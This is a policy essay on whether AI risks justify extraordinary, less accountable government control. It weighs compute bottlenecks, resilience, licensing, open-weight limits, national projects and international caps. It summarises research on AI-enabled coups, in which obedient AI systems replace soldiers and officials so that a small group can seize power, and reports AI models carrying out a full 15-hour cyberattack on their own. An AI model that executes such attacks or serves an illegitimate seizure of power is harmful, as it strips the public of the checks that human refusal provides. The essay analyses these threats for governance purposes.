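Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments can contain AI as they contained nuclear weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. Even with that bottleneck, containing the bomb took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. The basic techniques are widely known, and other states can match the best models within months.

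Leicht thinks AI is easy for a state to control because it depends on huge data centres, specialised chips and nervous investors. The two sides are partly describing different stages of a model's life. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running a finished one is cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government can therefore control a model by restricting computing power before the developer publishes the weights, but mostly can't afterwards.

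While the bottleneck in computing power lasts, it helps accountable control as much as unaccountable control. Inspectors can visit a handful of companies, and nobody needs to watch the whole population as in Bostrom's preventive policing. But the bottleneck may not last, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could break a system that depends on it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and wants legal thresholds to be based on what a model can do instead of on computing power.

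### Would rivals punish delay?

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Neither government trusts the other to slow down too, so a long halt by one country would be risky.

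Accountability usually involves much shorter delays. A judge who reviews an export order within a week does not stop anyone from training a model that week. The companies have accepted longer delays for safety. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's models were still the ones that solved AISI's hardest test in December.

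The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". The leading companies have an interest in rules that slow everyone, since they are ahead. But RAND gives a reason for caution that does not depend on their motives. It describes national competition over AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country that hurries into a disaster could lose ground in the other four.

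### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments are neglecting a milder measure. Resilience, as they define it, is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with extraordinary intervention, which has three marks:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse.
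- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can have one of these marks without the others, and it needs a stronger justification the more of them it has. The June export order had all three, since it restricted Anthropic because of what others might do with its models, and Congress took no part in it.

Advocates of resilience take the history of computer security as their model. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, learned to repair software faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because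 defenders have better access to their own systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that demands for control will escalate. A government might stop companies from releasing a model that finds software flaws. If an open model with the same ability appeared six months later, the government would have to restrict open models too. Customers could still reach similar models through online services, so it would license those services. It might end up deciding what scientists can publish and whether they can move abroad. The next powerful technology would start the process again. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of the first restriction to say where they would stop.

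Governments have sometimes reversed restrictions on powerful technologies. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption software and proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, in which terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about lasting surveillance by the FBI.

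Their essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks are abnormal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts much of their view of the economy and grants that American growth and employment still look ordinary. But he worries that AI may soon write better versions of itself, which no car or power station has ever done. He cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI has a 60 per cent chance of reaching this point by 2028. Thompson also argues that AI gains dangerous abilities its developers did not foresee. If so, he writes, the government may have to create "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

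AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same point more strongly. It predicts that self-improving AI will arrive within two to ten years and that the resulting models would overturn any calculation about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that began the debate, that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse.

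The December results partly support both sides. The older tools that Narayanan and Kapoor describe find faults, but a person still has to turn the faults into an attack. The Astra models carried out the whole attack themselves and built tools as they went, which weakens the comparison. Zero Energy also had many of the protections that supporters of resilience recommend, but it lacked people to notice the intrusion and respond, which is the protection most likely to stop a 15-hour attack. Haigh advised British organisations to repair flaws within hours, monitor their systems constantly and take old equipment offline. He said this advice was not new but had become more urgent.

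It is less certain that resilience will arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the sustained funding and coordination that resilience requires. They accept that restricting a model may help in the short run, and they consider government testing before release a mild intervention because it gives defenders time to prepare. So the realistic alternative to lasting control may be to hold a model back briefly while defenders repair the flaws it can find. In the minister's case, this would mean an order that ends when the water plants are safe.

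The claim that no milder measure would work is more plausible for an AI-designed disease than for a cyberattack, because a software flaw can be repaired in a day, while vaccinating everyone takes longer. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. Amodei fears that attackers have a much stronger advantage in biology than in computing.

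Of the three marks of extraordinary intervention, only bypassing the normal process of government directly concerns accountability. Congress could pass a law that let an agency block dangerous models but required it to give public reasons and allow appeals. The law would still be precautionary and burden companies that had harmed nobody, but it would not require giving up accountability. Someone can therefore agree with Thompson about the danger and still reject trading accountability for stability.

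### Why AI could make the exchange harder to reverse

AI could weaken two things that have helped to end exceptional powers: scrutiny by outsiders who can still act, and hesitation among the people who carry out orders.

Leicht argues that a government could use the best AI to keep others from getting it. The government could watch for developers who were catching up, use its own models to move further ahead, and monitor where chips went and what people ran on them. Earlier technologies didn't help rulers in this way, since owning a printing press does not stop others from printing. He thinks governments failed to lock down encryption because no one can contain that kind of software, whereas AI needs data centres that a state can find.

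Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments will keep losing control of AI. The shrinking gap between open and closed models supports them so far, but governments have not yet tried very hard to restrict chips and open models. Both outcomes are a problem for anyone who defends trading accountability for stability. If governments lose control, the public will have given up accountability for a few months of protection. The protection could last if governments keep control, but the tools that keep rivals out would also help the government stay in power.

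Leicht expects governments to take control whatever their critics say, and he considers the security risks real. He therefore proposes dividing the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. This would help only if the civilian agencies and the legislature could test the models themselves, because otherwise they would depend on the intelligence agencies' account.

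Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has held rulers back. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar explained that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country now needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did the work, a small group could proceed without their cooperation, and obedient systems would follow orders without the hesitation that some of South Korea's security forces showed.

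Hadshar argues that people might fail to unite against such a seizure of power even if almost all of them, including most of the rich and powerful, would lose from it. It could happen faster than institutions can respond, people might not notice it, and some of those who might resist could be growing too rich to object. The crowds in Seoul gathered because they could see soldiers outside parliament, but a slow change in who controls the government's software would give people no single event to react to.

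Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that citizens who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed but thinks elections could continue after they stopped mattering. Parties might use biased AI to choose their candidates, and a few people who controlled the leading systems might decide foreign policy and shape what voters read. Qureshi added that past totalitarian regimes eventually fell. This is only partly reassuring, because those regimes still depended on human police, soldiers and workers.

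A better reply is that AI cannot yet do all this. No government today can run an army or a civil service without people, and Hadshar herself said she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. The danger comes from powers that a government takes now and still holds when AI is good enough to replace those people.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, if their developers trained them to. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps with judges holding an "off switch". He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action have AI as capable as the AI the government uses against them. But military buyers have a reason to prefer obedient machines. The D.C. Circuit accepted the possibility that Claude might refuse a task as a ground for excluding Anthropic. A switch held by a court is easier to justify than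 a refusal that a company built in, because the court has to give reasons and another court can overrule it.

### Licensing before release

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which a public agency must certify before they can fly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protection against political favouritism. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's detailed version covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

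In November Amodei went further. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he would let the authorities block training as well as release, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The wait would also give an outside body time to examine the model.

A licensing agency could still refuse a model that the public had never seen, based on tests that no outsider could check. Only the details that would help an attacker need to be secret, so the agency could publish summaries of its decisions, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that the rules would be ineffective. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its own use, so he expects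 less careful companies to treat a legally required report as mere paperwork.

### Limits on open-weight models

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to restrict them has to act before release. But open weights support accountability. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to them, and that users can rely on a model that its provider cannot change or withdraw. If only closed models remained, outsiders would need a company's or government's permission to examine how AI works.

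Developers may be able to make open models safer without withholding them. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective, but that further training might undo it. Where such safeguards fail, a government could delay a dangerous open model's release instead of banning it, with a published threshold and a fixed expiry date for the restriction. Researchers could get supervised access in the meantime.

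### A single national project

A government could also build frontier AI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks democracies are more likely to move towards this gradually, through shareholdings, subsidies and defence contracts. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 per cent stake. Kalash warns that a state which owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. He would put any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, and leave safety rules to independent regulators and courts.

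A full national project would lose more accountability. The same government would develop the models, use them and judge whether they were safe, with no rival company able to expose a mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it classified its own medical experiments. AI does not require a single developer, since several competing companies have built frontier models. Hadshar is sceptical of a project modelled on the wartime bomb programme and prefers something like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with a governing body that contracts with several competing developers. She would also give legislators, judges and journalists access to the best models, so that the executive does not have them to itself.

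### International limits and the OpenAI proposal

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

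Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 at one point and 1/8 at the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Better models have lower perplexity. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested such limits a week earlier, to hold until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

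Diario TI notes that the plan names nobody to verify compliance, sets no penalty and gives governments no specific role. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check. The plan would leave the companies to make a decision that Altman and Brockman say belongs to society, and no forum could impose consequences on those companies.

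The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement and will put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year. Governments could solve the problem of verification with a treaty that provides for inspectors, but this would move decisions further from voters, who cannot remove a foreign inspector. Some of that distance is unavoidable, because a country that inspects only its own companies cannot reassure anyone else. Inspectors would also have to keep some technical details secret. National legislatures could still approve the limits, read the findings and vote regularly on whether to stay in the treaty.

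| Proposal | Accountability lost | Does the technology require the loss? | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | An agency can block a model for reasons that outsiders cannot check | No, except for details that would help an attacker | Fixed grounds for refusal, published test summaries and a quick appeal to a court |
| Limits on open-weight models | Outsiders need permission to examine how models work | Partly, because nobody can recall published weights | A public threshold, access for researchers and a date on which each limit lapses |
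| A single national project | The government develops, uses and judges the same models | No, several developers can work under the same security rules | Competing contractors, an independent regulator, and access for legislators and judges |
| International limits with inspection | Voters cannot remove the people who set and check the limits | Partly, because no country can verify a shared limit alone | Approval by legislatures, published findings and regular votes on renewal |

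### What the public wants

Wiblin cites polls, without naming the pollsters, that show strong support for regulation. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. About 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent too slowly.

These answers do not show that people would accept less accountable control. The questions are about whether there should be rules and how fast AI should develop, and someone who wants strict rules may still want Congress to write them and courts to enforce them. To measure support for trading accountability for safety, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would let the president restrict AI in secret if it made them safer, and whether their answer would change if a judge could review the order within a week.

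The figures are evidence against the idea that democratic government is too relaxed about AI to keep people safe. Posner and Vermeule trusted the executive to act while legislators hesitated. On AI, most of the public wants safety rules and Congress may be close to passing some, but the president is likely to stop them.
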